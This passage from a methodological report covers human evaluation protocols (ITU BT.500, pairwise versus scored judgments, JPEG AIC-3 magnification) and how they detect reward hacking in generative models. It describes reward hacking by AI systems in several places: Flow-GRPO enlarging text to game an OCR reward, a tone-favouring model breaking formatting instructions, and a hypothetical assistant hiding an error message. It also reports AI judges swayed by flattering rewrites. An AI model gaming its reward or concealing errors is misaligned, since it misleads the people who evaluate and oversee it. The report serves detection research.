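ITU also requires a 95% confidence interval for every average score. If N raters judged the picture and their scores have standard deviation S, the interval is

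average ± 1.96 × S / √N.

If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is 0.4 points with 15 raters and 0.9 points with three. The formula understates the margin for a panel as small as three.

### Tests outside the laboratory

Few AI studies take place in a laboratory. The ITU has separate recommendations for other settings, including P.910, which covers video for multimedia applications, and P.913, which covers tests of video and sound in any environment. BT.500 also contains a method for crowdsourced tests, where researchers cannot control raters' surroundings. This method reduces the influence of erratic raters without removing them.

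The method starts with each picture's average score. It then estimates each rater's bias b_i, which is how far that person's scores are above or below the averages in general, and inconsistency σ_i, which is how much the scores still vary once the bias is gone. From these it calculates a new score for each picture:

score = Σ (u_i − b_i)/σ_i² ÷ Σ 1/σ_i²,

where u_i is the score that rater i gave. It repeats these steps until the scores settle. A rater who is twice as inconsistent as another ends up with a quarter of the weight.

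ITU calls the quantity this method estimates the "true quality" of a picture, but the estimate comes entirely from what the raters have in common. The method works well for correcting careless ratings, but if most raters miss a fault, it will treat the few who see it as inconsistent and give them less weight.

### What AI papers report

Most AI papers report too little for readers to judge whether their human evaluations meet conditions like these. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers on image generation, mostly from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen used only automatic scores. Of the 20 that used human raters, 18 reported the number of images, 11 the number of raters and four the number of ratings per image. None reported how well the raters agreed.

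These papers are old by the field's standards, but Otani and colleagues also ran experiments that show why the missing details matter. In one, raters on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk scored 100 real photographs and 100 images generated by Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked about overall quality in general terms, the raters' agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.39 when they asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real and gave each grade a specific label.

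The choice of raters had an even larger effect. Otani and colleagues first accepted any adult with a long record of approved work. On a five-point scale of realism, these raters gave the generated images an average of 3.81 and the photographs 4.78. Workers with the site's "Masters" qualification gave 2.65 and 4.58, a gap twice as large. They also agreed with each other far more and took about twice as long over each task. A paper that used the first group without saying so would have made Stable Diffusion look much more realistic than it did to careful raters.

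Many of the papers in the survey used fewer than 100 images per model. Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets of prompts from their data on four generators and found that the generators' ranking could change by chance. They say in one place that a stable ranking needs more than 100 prompts and in another that it needs more than 500. In a separate test, they collected 60 ratings per image and found that Stable Diffusion's images sometimes appeared to match their captions better than real photographs did when only a few of the ratings were kept.

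Papers on text are more recent but not much more informative. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers that used people to evaluate long generated texts, all from major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They checked each paper for 20 items that a reader would need to understand or repeat the evaluation. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13.

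Nearly all the papers (98%) named the qualities that raters judged. Most gave the number of samples (85%) and the number of raters (77%). About half included the instructions to raters, and 46% reported how much the raters agreed. Only 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the judgments, such as training or a pilot study, and 6% described filtering out bad data. Confidence intervals or similar statistics appeared in 9%. No paper used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many judgments a study needs, to choose its sample size.

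Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however thin, so reporting may be worse than their figures suggest. Their percentages are also approximate, because in a trial their readers agreed with the lead authors on only 81% of the yes-or-no questions. Researchers may also have trained their raters carefully without mentioning it, but a reader who wants to use the votes as ground truth has no way of knowing whether they did.

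Among papers that gave the figures, the median study had three raters and 170 samples. If each sample were a single, independent pairwise judgment, 170 would usually be enough to detect a fault of half a JND, but not a quarter. The number of raters is a greater worry, because collecting more samples from the same three people won't reveal faults that all three miss.

Developers increasingly use human judgments to check whether AI judges are reliable, which makes mistakes in the human judgments more harmful. If the raters tend to approve a certain kind of hack, researchers will select an AI judge that approves it too, and may then apply that judge to millions of outputs. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used human judgments this way.

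### Human checks in papers on reward hacking

For many researchers who study reward hacking, human evaluation is a small supplement to automatic scores. Han and colleagues compared their own training method with several others, all using a reward for legible lettering that a text-recognition program scored. For the human check, a single rater, who was one of the paper's authors, looked at images for 30 prompts and chose the better image, or a tie, first for text accuracy and then for visual quality.

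Han and colleagues concluded that their method was competitive on text accuracy and generally better on visual quality. With 30 prompts and no ties, a method has to win at least 21 for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even then, the result would show only that this rater would probably prefer the method on other prompts of the same kind, not that anyone else would. In describing the protocol, Han and colleagues do not mention hiding which method had made each image, and an author who had spent months looking at such images might have recognised them anyway.

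Automatic scores supplemented this check. A competing method, FlowDPO, raised the text-recognition score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered a score for including the right objects in the picture from 0.63 to 0.46, and the score from HPSv3, a reward model, from 8.68 to 6.83. Han and colleagues' method raised all three. The evidence that FlowDPO damaged the images is therefore fairly strong even without the human votes. The evidence that their method did no damage is weaker, because it rests on one interested person's opinion and on automatic scores that could all miss the same flaws.

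Han and colleagues deserve credit for printing the exact instructions, showing the interface and stating who the rater was. They would score at least as well as the typical paper on Mei and colleagues' checklist, but that checklist measures disclosure, not the quality of the design.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, ran a larger study on a similar problem. They trained the image generator FLUX.1 to produce legible text, using their own method, GDRO, and a rival, Flow-GRPO. They used two versions of the Flow-GRPO model, one with the same text-recognition score as GDRO's, 0.87, and one trained further, to 0.95. They randomly picked 20 sets of four images, with one image from each of the three trained models and one from the original FLUX.1. In each set, 21 people chose the best image for text accuracy, match with the prompt and general quality. They could also declare a tie between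 the three trained models.

| Best of four | Text accuracy | Match with prompt | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 5% | 33% | 34% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 4% | 17% | 18% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Tie between trained models | 83% | 14% | 7% |

Wang, Chen and colleagues concluded that Flow-GRPO was hacking its reward. It had learned to make the lettering very large, which helped the text-recognition program but crowded out the rest of the picture. The votes support this conclusion well. The two Flow-GRPO models together won only 26% of the choices on general quality, fewer than either GDRO or the original model. The two models resemble each other and may have split the vote, but that alone can't explain why they lost, since their combined share was still the lowest.

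They also took the many ties on text accuracy to mean that the three trained models were about equally accurate, despite their different scores. This inference is less secure. If the scores were the share of images with correct text, a model at 0.95 compared with one at 0.87 on 20 sets would win fewer than two more sets than it lost. Raters would have declared a tie on most sets even if the improvement was real.

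The votes are also weaker evidence that GDRO does no harm than their number suggests. Of 420 votes on general quality, GDRO received 142 and the original model 139. If all the votes were independent, the margin of error on GDRO's share of those 281 votes would be about six percentage points. But they came from only 20 sets of images, and raters probably tended to agree about the same set. In the worst case, where all raters agreed on every set, the margin would be about 22 points. The study therefore can't rule out a modest loss of quality. Wang, Chen and colleagues say that GDRO does not prevent all hacking.

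Having established that Flow-GRPO's images were worse, Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for an automatic score that would fall as the hacking increased. They settled on UnifiedReward, an AI evaluator that scores images from 1 to 5 for match with the prompt, coherence and style. With r as the original reward and û as the average of these three scores, their corrected measure is

r × (û − 3) + 0.2.

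For a second task, drawing the right objects in the right places, the researchers left out the score for match with the prompt because it rose as hacking got worse. But their 21 raters had judged only the lettering task, so the researchers relied on their own reading of the images to decide which scores to trust on the second. They may well be right, since the examples they print have lost most of their detail, but a small panel could have checked their judgment.

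Human raters play an even smaller part in a paper on language models, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of reward hacking inside the model by measuring "energy loss", which is how much the total size of the model's internal signals shrinks as they pass through its last layer. Energy loss grew during training and was especially large for hacked answers. The researchers then trained models with a penalty for changes in energy loss and concluded that this reduced hacking.

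Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to decide which answers were hacked. GPT-4 also compared the new models with others, judging each pair of answers twice, once in each order. On one set of general questions, it rated the new method's answers better than those from standard training 68% of the time and worse 12% of the time. Miao and colleagues checked the result with a second AI model and human evaluators.

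They justified relying on GPT-4 by citing its strong agreement with human evaluations, and used the instructions that had produced the highest agreement with people in earlier work. So human judgment is still indirectly the ground truth, and reversing the order of the answers does not help detect hacks that people tend to miss.

### The case for lighter protocols

A researcher could fairly object that BT.500 was not written for evaluating chatbots. Screen brightness and viewing distance hardly matter for a paragraph of text, as long as raters can read it. The time limits also fit badly. If each comparison takes three minutes, five warm-up items use up half of a half-hour session. Even without warm-up items, 170 comparisons would take each rater 17 full sessions, and a panel of 15 would need more than 127 hours.

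Mei and colleagues accept that teams who change their models quickly may reasonably put speed ahead of thorough reporting, but they still want minimum documentation and an open admission of what is missing. Large faults need few raters. About ten judgments are enough to detect a fault of 2 JNDs, and the ITU ties the number of raters to the size of the effect. A formal study of 15 people would be a waste of money when hacking has turned photographs into flat drawings.

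These are good reasons to use a small panel to confirm an obvious hack, but not to declare a model free of hacks, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. Papers that propose a fix for reward hacking usually claim both that the old method hacks and that the new one does not. A few votes may be enough to support the first claim, but the second requires enough raters, hard enough prompts and a stated margin of error.

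Many of the remaining rules are not specific to television and would barely change a study's budget. These include using outside raters, explaining the task, shuffling the order and printing a confidence interval. Even a larger panel need not cost more. Three raters who each judge 170 comparisons spend about 25 hours on them. In the same time, 15 raters could judge 34 each, which still gives three verdicts per comparison and draws on five times as many people. However, erratic raters are harder to spot when each one judges fewer comparisons.

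For text, the closest equivalent of viewing conditions is the tools and time raters have. A rater with three minutes and no way to run a program can easily miss flaws, much like someone watching a television from too far away. BT.500 gives no figures for these conditions, but its principle of fixing and reporting them still applies.

The table compares ITU's main rules with what AI researchers report. Neither survey counted warm-up items, session length or order of presentation.

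| Rule in BT.500 | Danger it guards against | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15 raters, or call the study informal | A few people may share a blind spot | Median of three in Mei and colleagues' survey; one in Han and colleagues' study; 21 in Wang, Chen and colleagues' |
| No raters who helped develop the system | They may recognise its output or want it to win | Authors served as raters in 13% of the papers that described their raters |
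| Tests of eyesight and colour vision | Raters may be unable to see the fault | 14% of text papers gave any criteria for accepting raters; 2 of 20 image papers in Otani and colleagues' survey did |
| Instructions and separate training examples | Raters may apply different standards or remember answers | About half of text papers and 5 of 20 image papers included instructions |
| Warm-up items and sessions of up to half an hour | Unsettled opinions at the start, tiredness at the end | Not surveyed |
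| Random, balanced order | Position or tiredness may favour one system | Not surveyed; Miao and colleagues reversed the order for their AI judge |
| Critical test material | Easy items hide failures | Han and colleagues used the first 30 test prompts; Wang, Chen and colleagues chose 20 sets at random |
| Controlled screen, light and distance | Small faults disappear | 28% of text papers shared the raters' interface; image papers often left out such details |
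| Removal of erratic raters | Careless scores blur real differences | 6% of text papers described filtering their data |
| 95% confidence intervals | Chance differences look real, and real ones look like chance | 9% of text papers gave these or similar statistics |

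## Experiments on comparing versus scoring

The ITU's rules cover both comparisons and scores, so a developer cannot use them to choose between the two. Several teams have tried both on the same material. Comparing usually gives more consistent results from fewer judgments when the differences are small but visible. Its advantage is much smaller on text, and it discards information that matters for detecting reward hacking.

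### Four ways of judging the same photographs

Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012), in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, took ten photographs and made six altered versions of each, three with JPEG 2000 compression and three with a sharpening filter. Raters judged them on calibrated screens in darkened rooms, using one of four methods:

- **Single rating:** see one image for three seconds and grade it from "bad" to "excellent" on a five-point scale.
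- **Double rating:** see the original and an altered version one after the other, and grade both.
- **Forced choice:** see two versions side by side and pick the better one, with no ties and no time limit.
- **Choice with size:** pick the better version and mark on a sliding scale how much better it is.

Seventeen people used each rating method and 11 used each comparison method. Everyone repeated the test on three different days. The researchers then calculated an effect size for neighbouring levels of the same alteration, which is the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With a larger effect size, it takes fewer judgments to show that two images differ. Forced choice had a significantly larger effect size than either rating method.

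The table gives their estimates of how many repetitions (one rater judging one photograph's versions once) are needed to detect a typical difference between compression levels with 80% power. It also gives how many photographs most raters could finish in half an hour.

| Method | Repetitions, larger difference | Repetitions, smaller difference | Photographs per half-hour, 2 versions each | Photographs per half-hour, 11 versions each |
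|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | 38 | 66 | 65 | 20 |
| Double rating | 27 | 36 | 40 | 10 |
| Forced choice | 26 | 29 | 170 | 31 |
| Choice with size | 26 | 48 | 130 | 18 |

For the smaller difference, forced choice would take about five minutes of rating time per photograph and single ratings about half an hour. Part of this gap is due to the fixed viewing times in the rating methods. Asking how much better an image was took longer and brought no clear benefit.

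All four methods put the images in almost the same order, so the format mainly affected how much work the ordering took. Mantiuk and colleagues also warn that single ratings may be more efficient when differences are larger. No format helped when there was almost no visible difference. For two compression levels of one photograph, they estimated that forced choice would need more than 2,700 repetitions and single ratings about 2,100.

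### Where the extra sensitivity comes from

A rater's general leniency or readiness to reject cancels out in a comparison because it applies to both outputs. Researchers can correct scores for leniency afterwards, as Mantiuk and colleagues did, but this does not help if the rater becomes stricter halfway through a session. Scores are also coarse, so two outputs of slightly different quality may both deserve a "good".

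*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether scores, which can be turned into a ranking, contain at least as much information as direct comparisons. The researchers ran seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, five of which had known answers, and gave each task to 100 people. They randomly assigned each participant one of two versions. One asked for a number, such as a person's age, and the other asked which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors.

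| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when converted from scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

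Comparing was faster and more accurate every time. Shah and colleagues concluded that people do not compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

The spelling task most resembles looking for faults in a model's answer, and its results are the least encouraging. Comparing two texts still requires reading both closely. People who compared paragraphs took less than a third of the time but were wrong in 40% of comparisons, against about 50% for guessing.

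A single comparison also yields only one bit of information, so it has to be much less noisy than a score to be worth more. Shah and colleagues worked out how much less. Suppose that raters make n judgments of d items, spread evenly, and that the noise has standard deviation σ_c for scores and σ_o for comparisons. With enough judgments, the best achievable worst-case squared error per item is

scores: d σ_c² / n

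comparisons: between 0.0008 κ d σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) d σ_o² / n.

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)], where B is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the choice of format depends on the noise in each judgment. Since κ is never more than ¼, the factor 5/κ² is at least 80. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that comparisons are better unless scores are at least nine times as noisy. In less extreme cases it often doesn't establish which format is better, and Shah and colleagues recommend a small pilot on items with known answers. A developer could run one using outputs with planted faults.

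### No fixed level

Comparisons measure only differences in quality, so one output wins even when both are faulty. In the choice models described earlier, adding the same amount to every output's quality does not change the predicted votes.

One remedy is to let raters reject both outputs. Wang and colleagues offered the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that choosing a winner was pointless. They excluded these verdicts from their data, which was reasonable for training a reward model, but the verdicts would be among the most useful to keep when searching for hacks.

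Scores do not necessarily measure quality against a fixed level either. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe how the makers of LIVE, a well-known set of damaged images, collected ratings in seven sessions, each for one type of damage. The scale shifted between sessions, so they had to run eight more experiments to align the scores. Someone who has just seen 50 blurred pictures may not mean the same thing by "good" as someone who has just seen 50 grainy ones.

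Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, combined the two formats. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They scored each quality from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of paintings on it. Agreement between experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for scores. The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, which would favour comparisons, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers. This advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

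To recover a fixed level, Zhao and colleagues picked out paintings whose scores the experts agreed on and used them as anchors. They estimated each painting's quality q from the comparisons, while pulling the anchors towards their scores, and converted it to the five-point scale with

score = 1 + 4 × σ(aq + b),

where σ is the logistic function and a and b are chosen to fit the anchors. Two different ways of estimating q then gave almost identical scores. Without the anchors, the average gap between them rose from 0.16 to 0.28 points.

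The anchors define what the experts mean by a 2 or a 4, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that these definitions are universal. For hack detection, the anchors could be outputs that a developer already knows to be sound or faulty. If an output lost to a known hack, that would be a clear warning even if it beat other outputs.

### Cutting the cost of comparisons

Comparing every pair among n items takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten items and 4,950 for 100. A developer who compares two models on 200 prompts needs only 200 comparisons, which is manageable. The number becomes a problem when the developer wants to find out at which of 20 training stages a model began to hack, because each prompt then has 190 possible pairs.

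Most of those comparisons add little information, since a sharp image will predictably beat a ruined one. In *active sampling*, software uses the votes so far to choose the pairs likely to be most informative, often those of similar quality. *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (Mohammadi and Ascenso, 2023) simulated such tests by drawing votes from datasets in which people had compared all the pairs. With 10% of the comparisons, scores from active methods generally had a correlation above 0.9 with scores from the full set. With 35%, the correlation was close to 1 for most methods.

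Ling, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy for Boosting Pair Comparison and Improving Quality Assessment Accuracy*, begin with ratings instead:

1. Raters score every item.
2. For each rater, the software counts the higher-scored item of each pair as a winner and splits equal scores into half a win each.
3. It estimates each item's quality and how much opinions of that item vary.
4. It asks people to compare the most informative pairs, adds their votes to the record and repeats the previous step.

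Converted scores are noisier than direct choices, as Shah and colleagues found, but they are good enough to show which items are close.

Both teams judged success by how well the reduced test reproduced the full test's result. If all the raters overlook a hack, the reduced test will reproduce that mistake.

*Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (Mohammadi and Ascenso, 2024) describes a later method, in which a neural network predicts the result of each comparison and people judge only the pairs with uncertain predictions. This makes sense for ordinary image compression, but it adds a risk when the goal is to detect reward hacking, because a hacked output is often one that an automatic evaluator confidently and wrongly prefers. If the network makes the same mistake as the reward model, no person will see the pair. A developer who uses this method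 to look for hacks should also send people a random sample of the pairs with confident predictions.

### Scores and choices on text

For text, the evidence that comparing is better is weaker. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged news translations in three ways: marking every error in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The same three translators judged each text in all three ways.

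Agreement was low throughout, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Chinese to English, it was 0.22 when translators marked errors in one translation at a time, 0.25 when they marked errors in two side by side, and 0.24 when they only chose the better one. For English to German, the figures were 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24. Choosing therefore improved agreement very little over marking one translation at a time. Song and colleagues suspect this is because translators had to weigh accuracy against style and other qualities in their heads, and that marking the errors made the decision clearer.

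Showing translations side by side had a much larger effect on consistency. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it the same way in 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw them together, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. Song and colleagues estimate that simply choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, but they found it less able to capture subtle differences. It also leaves no record of what was wrong.

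Scores and choices can also disagree about which answer is better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores and choices for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. One group of 13 people scored answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between them, with ties allowed. The researchers combined three judgments for each item. The scores and choices gave the same result for only 41% of pairs.

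Most disagreements between the two formats were mild. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% they produced opposite winners. People using the same format disagree in a similar way. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a winner.

Bansal and colleagues' result is best compared with how often people agree when the format stays the same. For choices, they compared one rater with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half an agreement when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. By the same rule, agreement between their scores and choices works out to 63.1%. Much of the disagreement between scores and choices could therefore be ordinary disagreement between raters. The format may still matter, because the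 second figure compares two panels of three, which should agree more often than a panel and a single person.

Bansal and colleagues also found that the evaluation format could change which model looked better. They trained one reward model on scores and another on choices. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, supplied both kinds of feedback. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 instructions. When people compared the picked answers with a reference model's, using the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and using the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. That difference is well within chance, but the choice-trained model no longer had a clear lead. A developer who trains on comparisons would therefore do well to include some scores in the final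 evaluation.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of different raters by having the same people score two answers and then choose between them. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. When the two scores were equal, raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases, which supports the idea that choices capture finer differences than scores do. In 7.4% of the data, the scores differed but raters had no overall preference, probably because their individual preferences cancelled out.

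The close match is partly due to the method. People who have just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 are unlikely to choose the lower-scored one. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped pairs on which even these differed widely, which raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84. If only one rater in four had noticed a hack, this filtering could have removed that rater's verdict as an outlier.

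### Results from AI judges

The strongest evidence that comparisons reward superficial qualities comes from AI judges, and it may not carry over to people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers four open-weight language models preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. In comparisons, the models switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. When the models scored each answer separately, the order changed only about 9% of the time.

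In another test, the models had to judge only how well answers followed formatting instructions. Both answers in each pair followed all of them, so the right verdict was a tie. The models gave the two answers equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

One explanation is that a side-by-side view draws attention to whatever differs, relevant or not. Scores may also be more stable because they are less sensitive, in which case they would also miss small but real faults. Tripathi and colleagues did not run the experiment on people.

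AI judges are also inconsistent across formats. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5's scores and choices led to different results for 58% of pairs, close to the human figure. But GPT-3.5 gave many more ties than people did, and its scores and choices favored opposite responses in only 9% of pairs.

### A hacked answer that wins

One request in Tripathi and colleagues' test set asks for a summary of how to pay taxes that has exactly three paragraphs and includes certain keywords. Suppose answer A meets these requirements in plain prose, and answer B comes from a model trained with a reward model that favours a confident tone. Answer B sounds more authoritative, but it has five paragraphs and leaves out a keyword.

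Suppose also that the confident tone makes an answer seem 1 JND better to raters, while breaking the instructions makes it seem only 0.5 JND worse, because few raters count paragraphs. If the two effects add up, B is ahead by 0.5 JND and wins 63 of 100 comparisons, so the developer concludes that B's model has improved.

Now the developer shows the same 100 people answer B alone and asks, "Does this answer have exactly three paragraphs?" Nearly all of them will count and say no. The fault was just as visible before, but nobody had asked about it, and the tone could make up for it.

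An overall score from 1 to 7 might not have helped, because it also mixes tone with obedience, so B could easily have scored as well as A. Asking raters specifically about the formatting instructions exposes the hack, whether they compare the answers or score each one. "Which answer follows the formatting instructions better?" would probably favour A, but it would still produce a winner if both answers broke the rules. A yes-or-no question about each answer shows how many break them.

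### Which question suits which hack

Forced choice is the best of these methods when a model's images have become slightly worse in ways that are hard to name. Raters should compare each image with one that the original model made from the same prompt. Scores are likely to be too coarse to show the decline, and a yes-or-no question requires the developer to already know what is wrong.

For faults that are easy to see and name, such as extra limbs, garbled lettering or a missing object, raters should check each output separately. This measures the rate of hacking, which a win rate does not. When a fault is a matter of degree, as with images that have drifted towards photographic realism, it is better to show raters both images and ask which looks more like a photograph.

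To catch invented legal cases or programs that fail on difficult inputs, raters need a specific question, such as "Is this citation real?", and the means to answer it, such as a database or a way to run the code. The question is of little use if they can only guess. If the output does not show the fault at all, as when an assistant hides an error message, changing the format does not help until raters can see the full record of what the system did.

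Specific questions also detect only the hacks someone has thought of. To discover new ones, a developer can have raters mark errors in two outputs side by side, as Song and colleagues did, or explain their choices in writing, as Wang and colleagues did. Once a fault turns up repeatedly, the developer can add a question about it and count how often it occurs.

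## Experiments that magnify faults before raters see them

Even a well-chosen question helps little if the fault is too faint for raters to see. Researchers who work on image compression face this problem constantly, because the best codecs (programs that shrink an image file and later restore the picture) leave faults that most people miss. In 2021 the JPEG committee, which sets standards for image files, began work on a more sensitive test called AIC-3, short for Assessment of Image Coding. Researchers exaggerate the faults, which they call boosting, then have raters compare the boosted images and calculate how visible the faults would be without boosting.

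### Why ordinary ratings were too coarse

A five-point scale has weaknesses besides its coarse steps. Men and colleagues point out that a rater who has already given the top grade cannot score an even better image higher. The steps may also be uneven, so nobody can tell from a half-point difference how many people would notice it.

In their own rating experiment, Men and colleagues showed people a photograph beside a test image and asked them to grade the damage from 0 ("imperceptible") to 4 ("very annoying"). When the two images were identical, the average grade was still above 1. The researchers think raters expected damage because nearly every other test image had some. Developers who ask raters to score outputs for signs of hacking could get false alarms for the same reason.

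The JPEG committee's previous standard, AIC-2, includes a flicker test. Raters see the original image next to one that alternates rapidly between the original and a compressed version, and pick the one that isn't flickering. If they can't tell, the compression counts as visually lossless. The test is sensitive, but it only sorts images into visually lossless or not, so it can't show which of two visible faults is worse. Testolina, Lazzarotto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Performance of Subjective Visual Quality Assessment Protocols*, found that the AIC-2 methods gave stable results but were expensive and suited only a limited range of quality.

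### How AIC-3 works

Testolina and colleagues describe the new method in their 2024 study of compressed images. It has six steps:

1. **Zoom.** Researchers crop the source image and each compressed version to half their width and height, then enlarge the crops to the original size.
2. **Amplification.** They double the difference between the compressed version and the source in each colour channel. If a pixel has the value v in the source and v̂ in the compressed version, its new value is v + 2(v̂ − v). A pixel that should be 100 but came out as 103 becomes 106.
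3. **Flicker.** Each magnified version alternates on screen with the source, and each picture stays up for 100 milliseconds. A perfect copy looks still, while a faulty one flickers.
4. **Comparison.** Raters see two of these flickering images side by side for eight seconds. They pick the one that flickers more, or answer "Not sure".
5. **Comparison without magnification.** In a separate experiment, raters compare some of the same versions as they really are. They press a button to switch between the compressed images and the source, at most twice a second.
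6. **Rescaling.** Researchers turn each set of votes into a scale in JNDs, counting "Not sure" as half a vote for each side. They then fit a curve, ax + bx², that converts a fault's size on the magnified scale, x, to its size on the ordinary one.

In 2021, Men and colleagues tested zoom, amplification and flicker on ten photographs with seven kinds of artificial damage. Without boosting, raters who compared an image that had a fault of 0.25 JND with its source were right 52% of the time, below the 57% that Thurstone's model predicts. With all three methods together, they were right 88% of the time. By Lee's formula, a researcher would need several thousand votes to tell 52% from chance, but only about 14 for 88%.

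The benefit fades as faults grow. Beyond about 1.25 JND, raters were less sensitive to further damage with zoom and amplification than with no boosting. This may be partly because a pixel can't get brighter than white or darker than black, so software can't fully double a large error. Boosting is therefore most useful for faults that raters would otherwise miss.

### The 2024 crowdsourcing study

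For the first large test of AIC-3, Testolina and colleagues made 250 compressed images from five source images, using five codecs at ten levels each. They collected about 440,000 responses through Mechanical Turk. Boosting made the faults look about twice as large. After rescaling, the measurements were about twice as precise as those from ordinary comparisons, which would normally need four times as many votes to reach that precision.

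The crowd was much less reliable than these results suggest. Some questions were traps that paired the source image with its most heavily compressed version. Testolina and colleagues kept a batch of answers only if at least 70% of its trap responses were correct. Of 1,166 batches with boosting, 615 passed. The rejected batches also accounted for the bias towards "Right" on pairs of identical images.

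A boosted batch contained about 25 of these easy pairs on average, so someone who clicked left or right at random would have had about a 2% chance of passing. The filter tests whether raters are paying attention, but a rater who could see only the worst damage would still pass every time. Developers who check for reward hacking could use both kinds of question, with an obvious hack as the trap, but they would also need to plant some faint faults to find out how subtle a fault their raters can see.

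### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Unreliable raters were less of a problem in careful laboratory tests. *Fine-Grained HDR Image Quality Assessment From Noticeably Distorted to Very High Fidelity* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2025) applied AIC-3 to high-dynamic-range images, which have a wider range of brightness than ordinary ones. In four laboratories, 151 people gave 34,560 responses about 100 compressed images. The researchers kept 142 of 144 batches with boosting and 134 of 144 without it. Their filter differed from the one used in the 2024 study, but the contrast suggests that careless online raters, rather than the difficulty of the task, caused most of the rejections in that study.

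Each image had five levels of compression. The table shows how raters did when two versions were one, two or three levels apart.

| Levels apart | Correct, boosted | Correct, ordinary | "Not sure", boosted | "Not sure", ordinary | Time, boosted | Time, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 56% | 32% | 36% | 5.7 s | 10.8 s |
| 2 | 87% | 72% | 12% | 23% | 4.7 s | 9.4 s |
| 3 | 94% | 83% | 4% | 14% | 4.1 s | 8.1 s |

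With boosting, raters were faster and more accurate, although part of the time saved came from not having to press the button. For a fault of 1 JND, the 95% confidence interval averaged 0.27 JND in width, narrow enough to distinguish that fault from one of 0.5 JND.

A simpler method did not reach this precision. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) reports a test on the same 250 compressed images as the 2024 study. Raters switched between each image and its source in the same place on the screen, then scored the damage from 0 to 100. The scores correlated with the AIC-3 scale at 0.89, but they were inconsistent for moderate damage, and some compressed images were rated better than their sources. The researchers also discarded 104 of 179 batches for poor answers to trap questions. They recommend the method as a cheaper option when fine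 precision isn't needed.

Unlike AIC-3, the in-place method uses scores instead of choices and does not magnify faults, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered more. An earlier experiment by Men and colleagues suggests that magnification alone would not have solved the problem. When they added zoom and amplification to ratings, raters became more sensitive only to faults below about 0.75 JND.

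AIC-3 has also exposed errors in automatic scores. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2025) used it to test JPEG AI, a codec built on neural networks, and collected 96,200 responses from 459 people. Most of the 15 automatic measures rated JPEG AI's images too highly compared with those from older codecs. Even ColorVideoVDP, the measure that agreed best with people overall, had this bias. A proxy reward that works well on familiar outputs can likewise overrate those of a new system.

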